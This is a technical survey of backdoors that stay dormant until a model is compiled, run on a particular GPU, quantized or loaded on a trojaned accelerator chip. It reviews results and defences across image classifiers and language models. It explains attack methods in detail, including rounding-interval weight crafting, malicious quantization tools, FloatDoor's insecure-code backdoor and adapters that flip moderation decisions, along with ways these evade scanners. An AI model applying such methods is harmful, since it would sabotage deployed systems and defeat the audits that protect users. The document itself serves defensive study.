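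The victim does nothing unusual. A developer downloads a model from a public site, tests its accuracy, scans it for backdoors, and then compiles it with an official compiler to make it fast enough for the product. The attacker needs a copy of the same compiler, which is usually public, and a way to present the patch to the finished system.

The experiment tested six networks with three compilers (PyTorch's own, TVM and ONNX Runtime) on a CPU and a GPU, for a total of 36 combinations. The ranges below are across compilers and devices. The loss of clean accuracy is the drop from a compiled honest model to the compiled backdoored one.

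| Images | Networks | Attack success before compilation | Attack success after compilation | Loss of clean accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | ConvNet, VGG-16 | 9.7–10.8% | 100% | 0.3–3.0 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ResNet-18, VGG-19 | 1.0–1.5% | 99.9–100% | 0.3–1.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | ResNet-34, ResNeXt-29 | 0.6–1.9% | 96.6–100% | 0.6–2.1 |

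Before compilation, the trigger succeeds about as often as random guessing would. Afterwards it almost always works, though the 100% in the paper's abstract is rounded up, since ResNeXt-29 stayed near 97% in four of its six combinations. The accuracy loss is larger than in *BadNets*, but a developer who downloads the model has no backdoor-free version to compare it with. A careful developer can compare the original and compiled versions on clean images, but the two agreed at least 99.9% of the time.

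Chen and colleagues also scanned the models with four backdoor detectors before compiling them. These included Neural Cleanse, the best-known method of trigger reconstruction, and STRIP, which mixes an input with others and checks whether the model's answers stay suspiciously stable. All four gave the models scores similar to those of clean models and clearly different from those of models with a conventional backdoor. This is little evidence against the detectors, because the trigger does nothing before compilation and there was no active backdoor to find. The paper does not report running them on the compiled models. Neural Cleanse would be hard to use there because it relies on gradients (measures of how each input value affects the output), which compiled programs generally don't provide. STRIP needs only the outputs, so a defender could in principle run it on the deployed program.

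The attacker can also limit the trigger to one combination of compiler and hardware. In one test, the researchers tuned a model to respond to the trigger only when compiled with PyTorch's compiler for a GPU. The trigger worked on 99.8% of images there and on 10.8%, roughly chance, in the five other combinations. A defender who tested this model with a different compiler, or with PyTorch's compiler on a CPU, would see no sign of the backdoor. Without such tuning, backdoors prepared for one combination sometimes worked in others, and the backdoor in one VGG-19 model worked in all six.

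The method also worked with two more compilers, including Nvidia's TensorRT, with 100% success on the small CIFAR-10 network. It worked on two text classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, where the trigger was a bland sentence such as a disclaimer that the comment is personal. Success rose from 1–19% before compilation to 99% after.

### Are "natural triggers" backdoors?

The same researchers then looked for this weakness in unaltered models. They compiled 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, using PyTorch's compiler on a GPU. They adjusted ImageNet photographs until the original model's two highest logits were almost equal, then checked whether the compiled model gave a different label. If it did, they replaced the less important pixels with random values for as long as the attack still succeeded at least 80% of the time. They called the remaining pixels a natural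 trigger and found such triggers in 31 of the 100 models. The study included Microsoft's ResNet-50, which had over 220 million downloads.

Chen and colleagues present this as evidence that compilers may introduce backdoors by accident, but it isn't a backdoor as defined here, because nobody added the behaviour or chose the condition that triggers it. The search starts by constructing a near-tie, and every classifier with smoothly varying scores has near-ties. If one picture gets the label "cat" and another gets "dog", then somewhere on the way from the first to the second the two leading scores must be equal, and at such a point the label has to depend on rounding. The test for a flip also requires only that the two versions disagree, whereas a backdoor gives an answer that the attacker selected. These inputs are closer to adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to make an unaltered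 model go wrong. Someone who can adjust an image that finely could usually make one that fools both versions, without relying on the compiler.

The best argument for the stronger word is that the pattern still works when random values replace the rest of the picture, so it covers a whole family of images, as a conventional trigger does. But these triggers are very large. In one example the researchers could randomise only 25,373 pixels, so on an image of the usual 224×224 pixels the trigger would cover about half the picture.

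The finding still shows that decision equivalence fails for some popular models, not only for sabotaged ones. It may also fail for the other 69, since the search could have missed failures in them.

### The same weights on two chips

Changing the chip can have the same effect as changing the compiler. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, give a simple example. Take a 100×100 matrix in which every entry is 0.01, square each entry and add up the results. The exact answer is 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1. Computed as a matrix multiplication on two Nvidia GPUs, it comes out as

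0.99999994 on an A100, and 0.99999905 on an H100.

The A100's result is the largest 32-bit number below 1, and the H100's is sixteen steps below 1. The gap is about nine tenths of a millionth. The results differ because the two GPUs use different kernels for the multiplication, which group the terms differently.

Ordinary processors show the same effect. *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* traces differences in regenerated training labels to a mathematics library that picks its routines according to the processor. Forcing the library to use one processor's routines on the other made 4,991 of 4,992 records match.

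Möller and colleagues consider a victim who develops on one kind of GPU and runs the product on another. The attacker picks an input, such as a particular photograph, and then supplies a model that labels it correctly on the development machine and wrongly in production. The photograph contains no added pattern. The backdoor is triggered when that exact input runs on the production kind of GPU, so investigators who later rerun the photograph on a development machine get the right answer.

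The researchers tested three image classifiers on five GPU set-ups: an H100, an A100, an A100 divided by Nvidia's virtualisation software, an A40 and a Quadro RTX 6000. For every pair they made 100 attempts, each with a different randomly chosen target image and a fresh copy of the model. These are the average success rates for 32-bit arithmetic:

| GPU | Vision Transformer | ResNet-18 | EfficientNetV2-S |
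|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| A100 | 98% | 75% | 100% |
| A100, divided | 98% | 75% | 100% |
| A40 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| RTX 6000 | 94% | 100% | 100% |

Each of the two 75% entries is an average over four partner GPUs. The attack succeeded every time with three of the partners, but it could not succeed between the whole and the divided A100 because they gave bit-for-bit identical results on ResNet-18. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

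A success here means that the attacker managed to build a model that misreads one specific image, or a handful. The percentages therefore measure something different from those of Chen and colleagues, whose model misreads any image that carries the patch. When the researchers planted several unrelated images in the same model, the success rate stayed above 50% for up to four images, but the attack was ineffective with more. The attack suits someone who wants to get a specific picture past a specific system, but it is no use for controlling a model's answers in general.

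Targeting a single GPU is harder than separating two, because the model must behave normally on all the others. Möller and colleagues still succeeded in 90% to 99% of attempts for most combinations, but in only 64% to 69% for the Vision Transformer on three of the GPUs. In a separate test on the Vision Transformer, moving the target image close to a tie was enough in 56% of attempts, because the existing differences between GPUs then changed the result. Small further changes to the weights raised the success rate to 96%.

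### Language models

A language model performs far more arithmetic per answer than a small image classifier, and *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the numerical deviations compound until even a short question can produce different outputs on different systems. Two groups have built backdoors that exploit these differences.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations*, describe a backdoor that gives the attacker's answer only when the prompt contains a trigger word and the model is running on a faster, optimised backend. Developers often test a model in PyTorch's plain mode, which carries out operations one at a time, and then switch to an optimised backend for the product. The researchers tested the backdoor on seven open models with one to eight billion weights, and on four tasks with two possible answers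 each: whether a film review is positive, whether a medical treatment is safe, whether a robot should carry out an action, and which of two software tools to use.

| Backend | What it changes | Attacker's answer, plain mode | Attacker's answer, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductor | Compiles the model, fusing and reordering operations | 11% | 85.1% |
| CUDA Graphs | Records the GPU's sequence of operations and replays it | 41% | 61.7% |
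| 8-bit quantization | Stores the weights with fewer bits | 4% | 95.4% |

All the figures are averages over prompts that contain the trigger word, and those for plain mode follow from the paper's detailed results. They matter because, with two possible answers, tossing a coin would give the attacker's answer half the time. The result for Inductor is a real backdoor by that standard. The one for CUDA Graphs barely is. Two prompts in five already get the wrong answer in plain mode, so anyone who tried the trigger word there would notice, and the optimised backend raises the share only to three in five. This is not surprising, since replaying the same operations does not change their results. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to other adjustments that come with this mode, such as a different choice of kernels. (Quantization changes the weights themselves by much larger amounts.)

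Moving the models built for Inductor to vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, reduced the backdoors' average success rate from 85.1% to 55.3%. Some models kept most of the backdoor and others lost it. The tests were small, with 80 questions per task and a single run of each. They compared the model's scores for the two permitted answers instead of letting it write freely, so they provide limited evidence about backdoors in chatbots.

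In *FloatDoor*, Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) describe a backdoor that needs no trigger word and depends only on the platform, meaning the chip and the software that runs the model. They first ran one four-billion-weight model on 23 platforms, including Nvidia GPUs, Google's accelerators, server processors and Apple computers. The average difference in the model's internal values distinguished every pair of platforms except two pairs of closely related server processors. They then supplied weights that magnify such differences and let later layers act on them.

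In a harmless demonstration, the model began each answer with an invisible character that identified its platform. The character was correct 92% to 99% of the time, depending on which platforms the model had to tell apart. A more serious backdoor made a model with eight billion weights write insecure code. On programming tasks chosen because models often make mistakes on them, the backdoored model produced vulnerable code 49.0% of the time on an A100 and 15.7% of the time on an H200, compared with 11.8% for a model without the backdoor. Scores on two standard tests of general ability changed by less than two percentage points. An auditor with an H200 would have to notice a difference of about four points in the rate of vulnerable code, even on these programming tasks.

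FloatDoor needs no input trigger, so an attacker can use it without getting a patch or trigger word into the victim's input. It affects everyone whose provider uses the targeted platform, and Loose and colleagues point out that chips and cloud regions are unevenly spread across countries and organisations. An attacker could therefore target a rough group of people without contacting any of them. However, the success rate is lower than in the image experiments, and the attacker has to know which platform the victim uses and get access to one like it.

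### Defences

Fine-tuning is the defence with the best results. The user trains the downloaded model a little further on clean data before deploying it, which shifts the weights and disturbs the rounding the attacker relied on. Loose and colleagues warn that any change to the weights can erase the platform's signal, so they kept the first layers of their own model fixed.

| Backdoor | Fine-tuning | Attack success left |
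|---|---|---|
| Chosen image and GPU (Möller and colleagues) | One step on 256 images | 0–6% |
| The same | Three steps | 0–0.6% |
| Trigger word and Inductor (Wang and colleagues) | Later layers, small trusted dataset | 0–2% |
| Trigger word and CUDA Graphs (same paper) | The same | 0–13% |
| Trigger word and 8-bit quantization (same paper) | The same | 0–50% |
| Patch and compiler (Chen and colleagues) | Further training of three networks | 5%, 18% and 24% |

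Wang and colleagues summarise their best defence as leaving 2% or less, but that holds only for Inductor. Each figure in their rows is an average over four tasks. In the last row, the backdoor is much weaker but still present, since an honest model gives the attacker's answer on about 1%, 10% and 10% of the same images. The rows plausibly differ because a slight change in the weights removes a near-tie, while a network that has learned to magnify the numerical difference has more to unlearn. Fine-tuning also needs suitable data and computing time, and many people download a finished model to avoid needing either.

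Higher precision shrinks the rounding errors, but results conflict on whether it stops these backdoors. Loose and colleagues found that running their model in 32-bit arithmetic instead of 16-bit reduced the invisible-marker backdoor from 100% to zero. They did not report the same test for the version that writes insecure code. Higher precision left Wang and colleagues' backdoor with an average success rate of 77%, but the backdoor was no longer hidden in plain mode, where the models now also gave the attacker's answer to most triggered prompts. Möller and colleagues built their backdoors in 32-bit arithmetic, so using it is no defence against them. When they let the software drop to lower precision for some operations, between 10% and 25% of the backdoors survived.

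Random disturbance also gives uneven protection. Adding noise to the input cut the average success of Wang and colleagues' attack under Inductor from 85% to 47%, but on one model it fell only from 79% to 78%. The hardware backdoors withstood noise of up to about a thousand rounding steps and failed soon beyond that. Running several copies of the target image in one batch, which can change the order of additions, removed almost all of these backdoors in some set-ups and almost none in others. Setting the smallest tenth of the weights to zero reduced the FloatDoor marker to zero with almost no loss of accuracy.

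In all these trials, the researchers built the backdoor before applying the defence. Loose and colleagues concede that an attacker who expected a particular defence might be able to build a backdoor that survives it, and leave that question open.

Research on accidental label changes suggests a check that needs less computation. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) describes a checker that reruns a text classifier under fixed conditions only when the top two scores are close. With its threshold set on separate data, the checker reran about 22% of requests and caught all 44 changed labels. It should work well against Möller and colleagues' backdoors, which depend on a near-tie in the final scores, though nobody appears to have tried this. It would probably miss Chen and colleagues' backdoors, because the network magnifies their difference before it reaches the output, so the wrong answer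 can win by a wide margin.

Checking the compiler does not help either. Chen and colleagues note that existing verification tools look for logical errors in a compiler's transformations, and these transformations contain none. A tool would also have to bound the numerical deviation. Making every platform add numbers in the same order would remove the trigger but slow computation.

The remaining option is to test the model exactly as it will run, with the same compiler, settings and type of chip. Whether this exposes a backdoor depends on what else the backdoor needs. FloatDoor needs nothing else, so an auditor who ran the programming tasks on an A100 would see vulnerable code in about half the answers. Backdoors that also need a patch or a trigger word would pass ordinary tests on the compiled model, because the test inputs contain neither. Testing would reveal one of Möller and colleagues'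 backdoors only if the auditor used the right chip and the exact photograph the attacker had chosen.

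## Backdoors that appear when a model is quantized

Quantization can change a model's numbers thousands of times more than switching compilers or chips does, and a quantization-conditioned backdoor exploits this. The full-precision model behaves well but becomes harmful once someone quantizes it.

### How rounding hides a behaviour

Each stored integer represents a range of original weights. For example, a 4-bit scheme with a scale of 0.1 stores every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 as 3, which the running model uses as 0.30. It stores every weight between −0.25 and −0.15 as −2, which becomes −0.20.

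Suppose an attacker trains a harmful network in which one unit has weights 0.30 and −0.20 and passes on a signal when its weighted sum exceeds 0.05. A trigger sets both of the unit's inputs to 1, so the sum is 0.10 and the backdoor activates. The attacker then adjusts both weights until the trigger no longer makes the unit pass on a signal, keeping each weight within the interval of values that quantize to the same number, and publishes the adjusted network.

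| | Rounding interval | Published weight | Stored integer | Weight after quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.26 | 3 | 0.30 |
| Second weight | −0.25 to −0.15 | −0.24 | −2 | −0.20 |
| Sum when the trigger is present | | 0.02 (silent) | | 0.10 (active) |

The trigger does nothing in the published weights, so testing them won't activate the backdoor. Quantization restores the harmful network because its weights and the published weights round to the same integers.

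Each weight moved by only 0.04, but both moved in the same direction, so the changes added up. The effect grows with the size of the layer. Each output of the digit classifier is a sum of 512 products. With a scale of 0.005 and every input equal to 1, ordinary rounding errors mostly cancel, typically changing the sum by about 0.03. If an attacker makes all 512 weights round in the same direction, the sum can change by up to 512 × 0.0025 = 1.28, about forty times as much. 8-bit quantization can therefore transform a model that an attacker has prepared while barely affecting an ordinary one.

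### Origins in image classifiers

Two groups described the attack in 2021. In *Qu-ANTI-zation*, Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021) trained networks to give right answers at full precision and wrong ones after quantization. One classifier labelled 93.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at 32 bits but only 10.0% at 8 bits, which is no better than guessing. A classifier trained without the attack lost no accuracy at 8 bits. The researchers could also limit the errors to one class, or make them appear only when the image contained a particular patch.

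Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, attacked models that users convert with TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running models on phones and small devices. The backdoor was meant to work only after quantization. Training for this in one step gave unstable results, so they first trained a backdoored network, then trained the backdoor out of the full-precision version while preserving it in the quantized one. The attack success rate after quantization was close to 100%. Google's team confirmed that adjusting TensorFlow Lite would not stop the attack, because the weakness comes from quantizing trained models in general.

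Later work extended this two-step method to language models. *AGENTQ* (2026) credits Egashira and colleagues with the first such attack, in 2024. It applies the idea to language models that act as agents, and finds that the existing methods do not transfer directly to them. Other researchers extended the attack to more quantization tools and reduced what the attacker has to control.

### Crafted weights on a model-sharing site

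The 2024 attack worked only on simple quantization schemes, where an attacker can calculate each weight's interval exactly. But many people run language models on their own computers from GGUF files, the format used by llama.cpp and ollama. The most common GGUF schemes search for the scale and offset that best fit each small block of weights, so a weight's interval depends on the other weights in its block.

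Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, showed that an attacker does not need exact intervals. They estimated a narrower interval from the gap between each weight and its quantized value, and kept most of the later training within those limits. Some stored integers still changed, but enough stayed the same for the harmful behaviour to survive.

The attacker in this study publishes only full-precision weights. A well-meaning volunteer converts them to GGUF and uploads the result. Because the volunteer doesn't tamper with the conversion, anyone who repeated it would get the same harmful file.

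The researchers prepared one set of weights for each behaviour, designed to work in nine GGUF formats at once. These are the results for Llama 3.1, a model with eight billion weights:

| Measure | Original model, full precision | Crafted model, full precision | Crafted model, nine GGUF formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code samples with no detected vulnerability | 71.5% | 100% | 11.3–44.4% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.9% | 23.9–85.9% |
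| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.6% | 21.1–31.7% |

For each row, the paper's abstract gives the difference for the format where the attack worked best, but the attack had a clear effect in all nine. At full precision, the crafted model wrote safer code than the original, which would make it more attractive to download. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed within half a point of the original's.

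Safety training did not prevent the attack. Four smaller models trained to refuse harmful requests complied with between 0% and 15% of them at full precision, and between 75% and 94% after 4-bit quantization. The attack worked only partly with two other quantization tools, HQQ and GPTQ. The crafted models still wrote insecure code, but mentioned McDonald's in only about 1% of answers.

### A malicious quantization tool

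An attacker who controls the quantization tool can start from honest weights. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, consider a developer who sends a model to a conversion service, or uses an open-source tool that someone has tampered with. Their attack, QuRA, changes only the direction of rounding. For a weight *w* and scale *s*, the tool stores

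⌊*w* / *s*⌋ + *r*, where *r* is 0 or 1,

and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. An ordinary tool picks whichever value of *r* gives the nearer integer. QuRA can pick the other one, for instance by storing 0.26 as 2 instead of 3 when the scale is 0.1.

Developers normally give the tool a small set of sample inputs to help it choose ranges. QuRA adds a trigger to copies of these samples, then estimates which rounding direction for each weight would favour the attacker's answer and which would preserve accuracy. If the two directions match, it rounds that way; otherwise, it favours the backdoor for a small share of the weights and accuracy for the rest.

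| Model and data | Loss of clean accuracy, 4-bit (points) | Attack success, 4-bit | Loss of clean accuracy, 8-bit (points) | Attack success, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 87.8% | 3.2 | 35.1% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | −0.4 | 78.5% | 32.9 | 95.3% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.9 | 100% | 0.4 | 83.6% |
| Vision Transformer, CIFAR-10 | −0.9 | 100% | 0.3 | 99.2% |
| BERT, film reviews | 0.3 | 100% | 0.8 | 99.2% |

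Accuracy losses are relative to the same model after ordinary quantization, and a negative loss is a gain. The attack is weaker at 8 bits because the steps between values are about 18 times smaller, so each rounding choice matters less. At 8 bits, the attack reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by a third, which any accuracy test would reveal, but such a test would not expose the attack on the Vision Transformer or BERT.

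QuRA's success depends largely on the choice of trigger. It searches for a patch that already pushes the clean model towards the attacker's answer, and rounding then strengthens that push enough for the attack to succeed. Without that search, the attack success rate on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 at 4 bits fell from 88% to 3%.

Scanning the original weights can't reveal this backdoor, because it exists only in the quantization tool's output. Chen, Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the quantized weights with the originals and looking for unusual rounding errors, but they did not test this. Some legitimate tools also round away from the nearest integer to preserve accuracy, so an unusual rounding error is not proof of tampering.

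### An adapter for a trusted model

The most limited of these attackers controls only an adapter, not the model or the tool. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that specialises a language model for a task. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments Only Requires a Disguised Adapter* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies this attack. Let *W* be the trusted model's weights, *Q(W)* their quantized version and *A* the adapter's contribution. The owner tests *W* + *A* but deploys *Q(W)* + *A* to save memory.

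The quantized and original weights differ by *Q(W)* − *W*, the rounding error of the trusted model. Anyone can calculate this error in advance for a public model and a common quantization tool. The researchers trained adapters to give correct decisions when the error was absent, but to give the attacker's decision on one chosen class of inputs when it was present. The backdoor therefore activates when a quantized model receives an input on the chosen subject, such as a request about a restricted substance. The input needs no special word or pattern.

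| Adapter's task | Decision the attacker wants | Attack success, full precision | Attack success, five 4-bit methods | Same decision from an honest adapter, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderating content | "Safe" for unsafe content | 7.3% | 47.7–94.0% | 6.7–10.0% |
| Judging financial news | "Neutral" for negative text | 1.3% | 94.3–100% | 0–4.3% |
| Choosing a software function | A different function | 0% | 88.0–97.6% | 0% |

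The attacker does not need to know the owner's exact set-up. The attack's success rate ranged from 25% to almost 100% when three of the methods were used at settings not used in training. It was between 40% and 78% with three other 4-bit tools, but only 12% to 16% with an 8-bit tool. Merging the adapter into the model before quantizing reduced the average success rate to between 43% and 63%, depending on the task.

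Under one quantization method, the function-choosing adapter also gave the attacker's answer to 14% of requests outside the target class. The backdoor was hard to detect from the adapter's weights, because their overall size and other summary measures barely differed from those of an adapter without a backdoor.

### Detectors on quantized models

Scanning before quantization misses these backdoors because they are not yet active. Ma and colleagues ran four detectors on their full-precision models, and none found a backdoor. Scanning afterwards also has problems, even with ordinary backdoors. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, planted a *BadNets* backdoor in two image classifiers, one for CIFAR-10 and one for traffic signs, and ran five standard detectors on them at three levels of precision.

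| Precision | Detections in ten trials | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 2 | 99.4–99.8% |
| 8-bit | 0 | 99.4–99.8% |
| 4-bit, simulated | 1 | 91.0–99.3% |

Of the five detectors tested in the paper, only Neural Cleanse, the trigger reconstruction method, detected the backdoor at full precision. The paper concludes that 8-bit quantization defeats all five, but the other four had already failed before quantization. Neural Cleanse looks for a class that can be triggered by a much smaller pattern than the other classes need. At full precision on CIFAR-10, the attacker's class needed a pattern of size 215.6, against a median of 282.1. After 8-bit quantization, the search returned 27.9 for every class. The network's accuracy and attack success were the same to one decimal place, so the network had hardly changed. The more likely explanation is that the gradient-based search no longer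 worked on the quantized program.

A defender could scan a copy of the quantized model in which the rounded weights are stored as ordinary 32-bit numbers, so that gradients remain available. Pandey and Ye's simulated 4-bit test stored the weights this way, and Neural Cleanse again found the backdoor in the traffic-sign classifier, though it missed the one in the CIFAR-10 classifier, whose accuracy had fallen to 53%. Pandey and Ye recommend scanning before quantization, testing defences on the exact configuration that will be deployed, and watching for changes in behaviour after quantization. The early scan suits ordinary backdoors, while quantization-conditioned ones call for the later checks.

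A detector that works on quantized models may still fail against an attacker who designs triggers to evade it. Neural Cleanse flagged seven of the nine image classifiers that Chen, Zhang and colleagues attacked with QuRA. When the researchers redesigned the triggers to evade Neural Cleanse, it flagged none.

An audit that compares a model's answers before and after quantization doesn't require gradients. Li, Zhu and colleagues gave both versions the same labelled questions and counted those that only the full-precision version answered correctly. Across 15 combinations of task and quantization method, this audit rejected the malicious adapter at least 99% of the time and a benign one at most 4% of the time.

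The audit's result depends on how many of its test examples concern the attacker's chosen subject. For content moderation, the audit used 60 unsafe examples and rejected an adapter only if it made new errors on more than 12.5% of them, which means at least eight. If fewer than eight examples concerned the attacker's subject, the backdoor could pass.

### Repairs

Hong and colleagues found that only retraining the whole network reliably removed their attacks. Ma and colleagues proposed adding random noise to the weights before quantizing, which takes less computation. The noise pushes some weights into neighbouring intervals and breaks up the pattern of roundings. However, the right amount of noise depends on the model. Egashira and colleagues found that one model needed ten times as much noise as another, and that the larger amount noticeably harmed the model that needed less.

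Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, replace the random noise with a deliberate push. Their method, QVec, borrows from task arithmetic, which edits a model by adding or subtracting differences between sets of weights. It quantizes the model once, measures how far each weight moved, and shifts the original weight a fraction α of that distance the other way before quantizing again:

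new weight = *W* − α × (*Q(W)* − *W*).

In the two-weight example, quantization raised both weights by 0.04. With α = 0.3, QVec lowers each by 0.012, to 0.248 and −0.252. These round to the integers 2 and −3, so the sum becomes 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10 and the unit does not activate. If weights are spread evenly within their intervals, α = 0.3 changes about 23% of the stored integers, which helps explain why the repair also affects ordinary performance.

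QVec needs the full-precision weights and a small test set for finding values of α that preserve accuracy. The paper says QVec needs no triggered examples, but the published procedure chooses among the acceptable values using attack success, which a defender who doesn't know the attack can't measure.

On a ResNet-18 with one of Hong and colleagues' backdoors, QVec reduced the attack success rate at 8 bits from 98.2% to 0.1%, while accuracy fell from 90.2% to 88.8%. On MobileNetV2 with CIFAR-10 at 4 bits, between 9% and 18% of attacks still succeeded. In a small language model, QVec cut the share of answers mentioning an attacker's keyword from at least 80% to 0.07%, but in one format the MMLU score fell by seven points.

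*REQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) leaves the quantized weights unchanged and adds a correction. For each of 50 harmless prompts, it feeds the same input to the full-precision and quantized versions of each layer and records the difference between their outputs. It then finds the directions in which the differences are largest and restores the full-precision output along them. The defender needs both versions of the model but does not need to know about the attack or train the model further. A compact version keeps at most 32 directions per layer.

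Seo and colleagues compared the repairs on four language models with up to three billion weights. The second column gives the worst average across quantization formats for three attacks based on rounding intervals, each with three harmful behaviours. The third column covers a different attack, tested separately.

| Repair | Worst attack success, interval attacks | Average attack success, outlier attack | Change in MMLU, interval attacks (points) |
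|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 68.2% | 0 |
| Random noise, best level tested | 10.9% | 58.7% | −2.7 to +0.7 |
| QVec | 6.2% | 65.6% | −11.4 to −4.9 |
| ReQOR, compact | 11.8% | 6.9% | +0.5 to +2.3 |
| ReQOR, full | 11.3% | 0.3% | +0.9 to +3.2 |

Well-chosen noise did about as well as ReQOR against the interval attacks, though a defender would have to know the right noise level. QVec let the fewest attacks succeed but harmed ordinary performance the most. The comparison may exaggerate that harm because it used α = 0.3 for every model instead of tuning it for each one. ReQOR improved MMLU scores because it also repairs some of the ordinary damage from quantization. The full version of ReQOR increased the average model's memory use from 2.81 to 4.90 GiB, giving up about 30% of the space that quantization had saved, while the compact version took 2.90 GiB.

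Small adjustments to the weights can fail against the outlier attack, in which the attacker inserts a few very large weights that increase the scale for their whole group. If the 0.635 in the earlier 8-bit example were 63.5, the scale would rise from 0.005 to 0.5, and the other two weights, −0.218 and 0.043, would both round to zero, even with a little added noise. ReQOR can restore their effect because it compares what the layers compute.

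ReQOR could fail if an attacker made the two versions behave almost identically on harmless prompts, a case that Seo and colleagues did not test. Both repairs also require the full-precision weights, which someone who downloads only a GGUF file does not have. Yang and colleagues exclude malicious quantization tools from QVec's scope. An owner who suspects such a tool and still has the original weights can quantize them again with a different tool.

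## Backdoors built into the accelerator chip

An owner who distrusts a compiler or quantization tool can repeat the step with different software, but the buyer of a chip cannot remake its circuits and has no easy way to inspect them. A hardware trojan is a malicious change made to a circuit during its design or manufacture. It usually consists of a trigger circuit, which detects a condition, and a payload circuit, which then does the damage. In an accelerator, the payload can alter weights or scores while the model runs, even if the released weights and the compiled program are clean.

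### Who handles a chip before it is sold

Few companies make a whole chip by themselves. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) points out that most chip design companies no longer own a modern factory and send their layouts to an outside one. These companies also buy parts of the design from others.

| Party | What it contributes | How it could insert a trojan |
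|---|---|---|
| Supplier of circuit blocks | Ready-made designs for parts of a chip, such as an accelerator | Hide it in a block before selling it |
| Design house or integrator | The complete design, combining bought blocks with its own circuits | Alter the design files |
| Supplier of design tools | Software that turns a written description into circuits and a layout | Add circuits during the translation |
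| Factory | The finished chips | Change the layout before production |

Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023), in *Evil from Within*, also count anyone who intercepts the files between companies as a possible attacker. They note that one dishonest participant is often enough to carry out the attack.

All these parties finish their work before the chip reaches a customer, and often before the model it will run exists. This is a problem for an attacker who wants, for example, to make a car misread a stop sign, because that requires knowing the neural network the car runs. An accelerator also holds only part of a model at a time and has no record of which model or layer the incoming numbers belong to.

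One way around the problem is to do damage that requires no knowledge of the model. Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026), in *FINN-Tro*, tampered with FINN, an open-source compiler that turns a quantized network into a dedicated circuit for an FPGA. (An FPGA is a chip whose circuits the owner can rearrange after purchase by loading a configuration file.) Their trojan sits in the last layer and counts images. From the fifth image on, it adds a large amount to the score of one class, either for every later image or only for every fifth one. On a digit classifier, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 10.1% in the permanent mode and to 76.2% in the periodic mode. The second figure is close to what simple arithmetic predicts, with four images in five unaffected:

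0.8 × 93.0% + 0.2 × 10.1% ≈ 76.4%.

FINN's own check missed the trojan because it runs a single image and resets the circuit each time, so the count never reaches five. Testing the finished board on a few hundred images would reveal this version. But the attacker could choose a much higher count, so that the errors begin only after the buyer has finished testing. *Tiny Changes, Big Drops* describes six similar trojans that gradually reduce a small network's accuracy, in the worst case to 15.2%. Such trojans can ruin a system, but they can't target a particular image or person.

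### A trojan that waits for its model

Warnecke and colleagues solve the timing problem by leaving part of the trojan empty until the chip is in use. Before manufacture, the attacker adds a small hidden memory and a switch to the part of the accelerator that fetches weights. The chip works normally at first because the hidden memory contains no replacement weights. Once the chip is in a car, for example, the attacker obtains a copy of the car's traffic-sign model, works out which weights to change, and loads the new values into the hidden memory, perhaps through a remote update or during a workshop visit.

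From then on, the trojan compares the memory address of each incoming batch of weights with a stored list. When an address matches, the trojan passes on the attacker's values instead of the originals. This is a weight-based backdoor, but the changed weights exist only inside the chip, so the model still passes a cryptographic check and a scan of it finds nothing.

The hidden memory takes up circuitry, so the attacker wants to replace as few weights as possible. Let θ be the original weights, δ the changes to them, and ‖δ‖₀ the number of changes that are not zero. Let *F* be a set of pictures of stop signs and *T* the trigger. Warnecke and colleagues define a minimal backdoor as the solution to this problem:

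minimise ‖δ‖₀ such that, for every picture *x* in *F*,

model(*x*; θ + δ) = "stop" and model(*x* + *T*; θ + δ) = "right of way".

The condition on *x* alone keeps ordinary stop signs classified correctly, and the condition on *x* + *T* creates the backdoor. Training follows gradients, but a count of changed weights has no gradient, so the researchers solved an approximate version of the problem. They trained only the final layer and penalized changes to its weights. They used 30 photographs of stop signs that they took themselves, so an attacker doesn't need the original training data. They then applied the changes one at a time, largest first, until the trigger worked on 90% of unseen images.

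Quantization complicates the choice of penalty. A penalty that approximates the number of changes produces very few changes, but each is large. As in the outlier attack on quantized models, a few very large weights increase the scale for their whole group. Nearly every stored integer then changes, and the trojan would have to replace them all. A penalty on the total size of the changes produces more changes but does not affect the scale.

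| Trigger, share of the image | Changed weights with a penalty on their number | The same after quantization | Changed weights with a penalty on total size | The same after quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 139 | 43,739 | 617 | 617 |
| 2.25% | 13 | 43,739 | 80 | 80 |
| 4% | 3 | 43,739 | 63 | 63 |
| 6.25% | 2 | 43,739 | 7 | 7 |

Larger triggers need fewer changes because they have a stronger effect on the network, though people are more likely to notice them on a real sign.

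For the full experiment, the researchers built the trojan into a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx and ran the modified design on an FPGA. Xilinx encrypts the design, but the encryption standard has known weaknesses that let an attacker recover, alter and re-encrypt the files. The model was VGG-16, trained on German traffic signs, and the trigger was a square covering 6.25% of the image.

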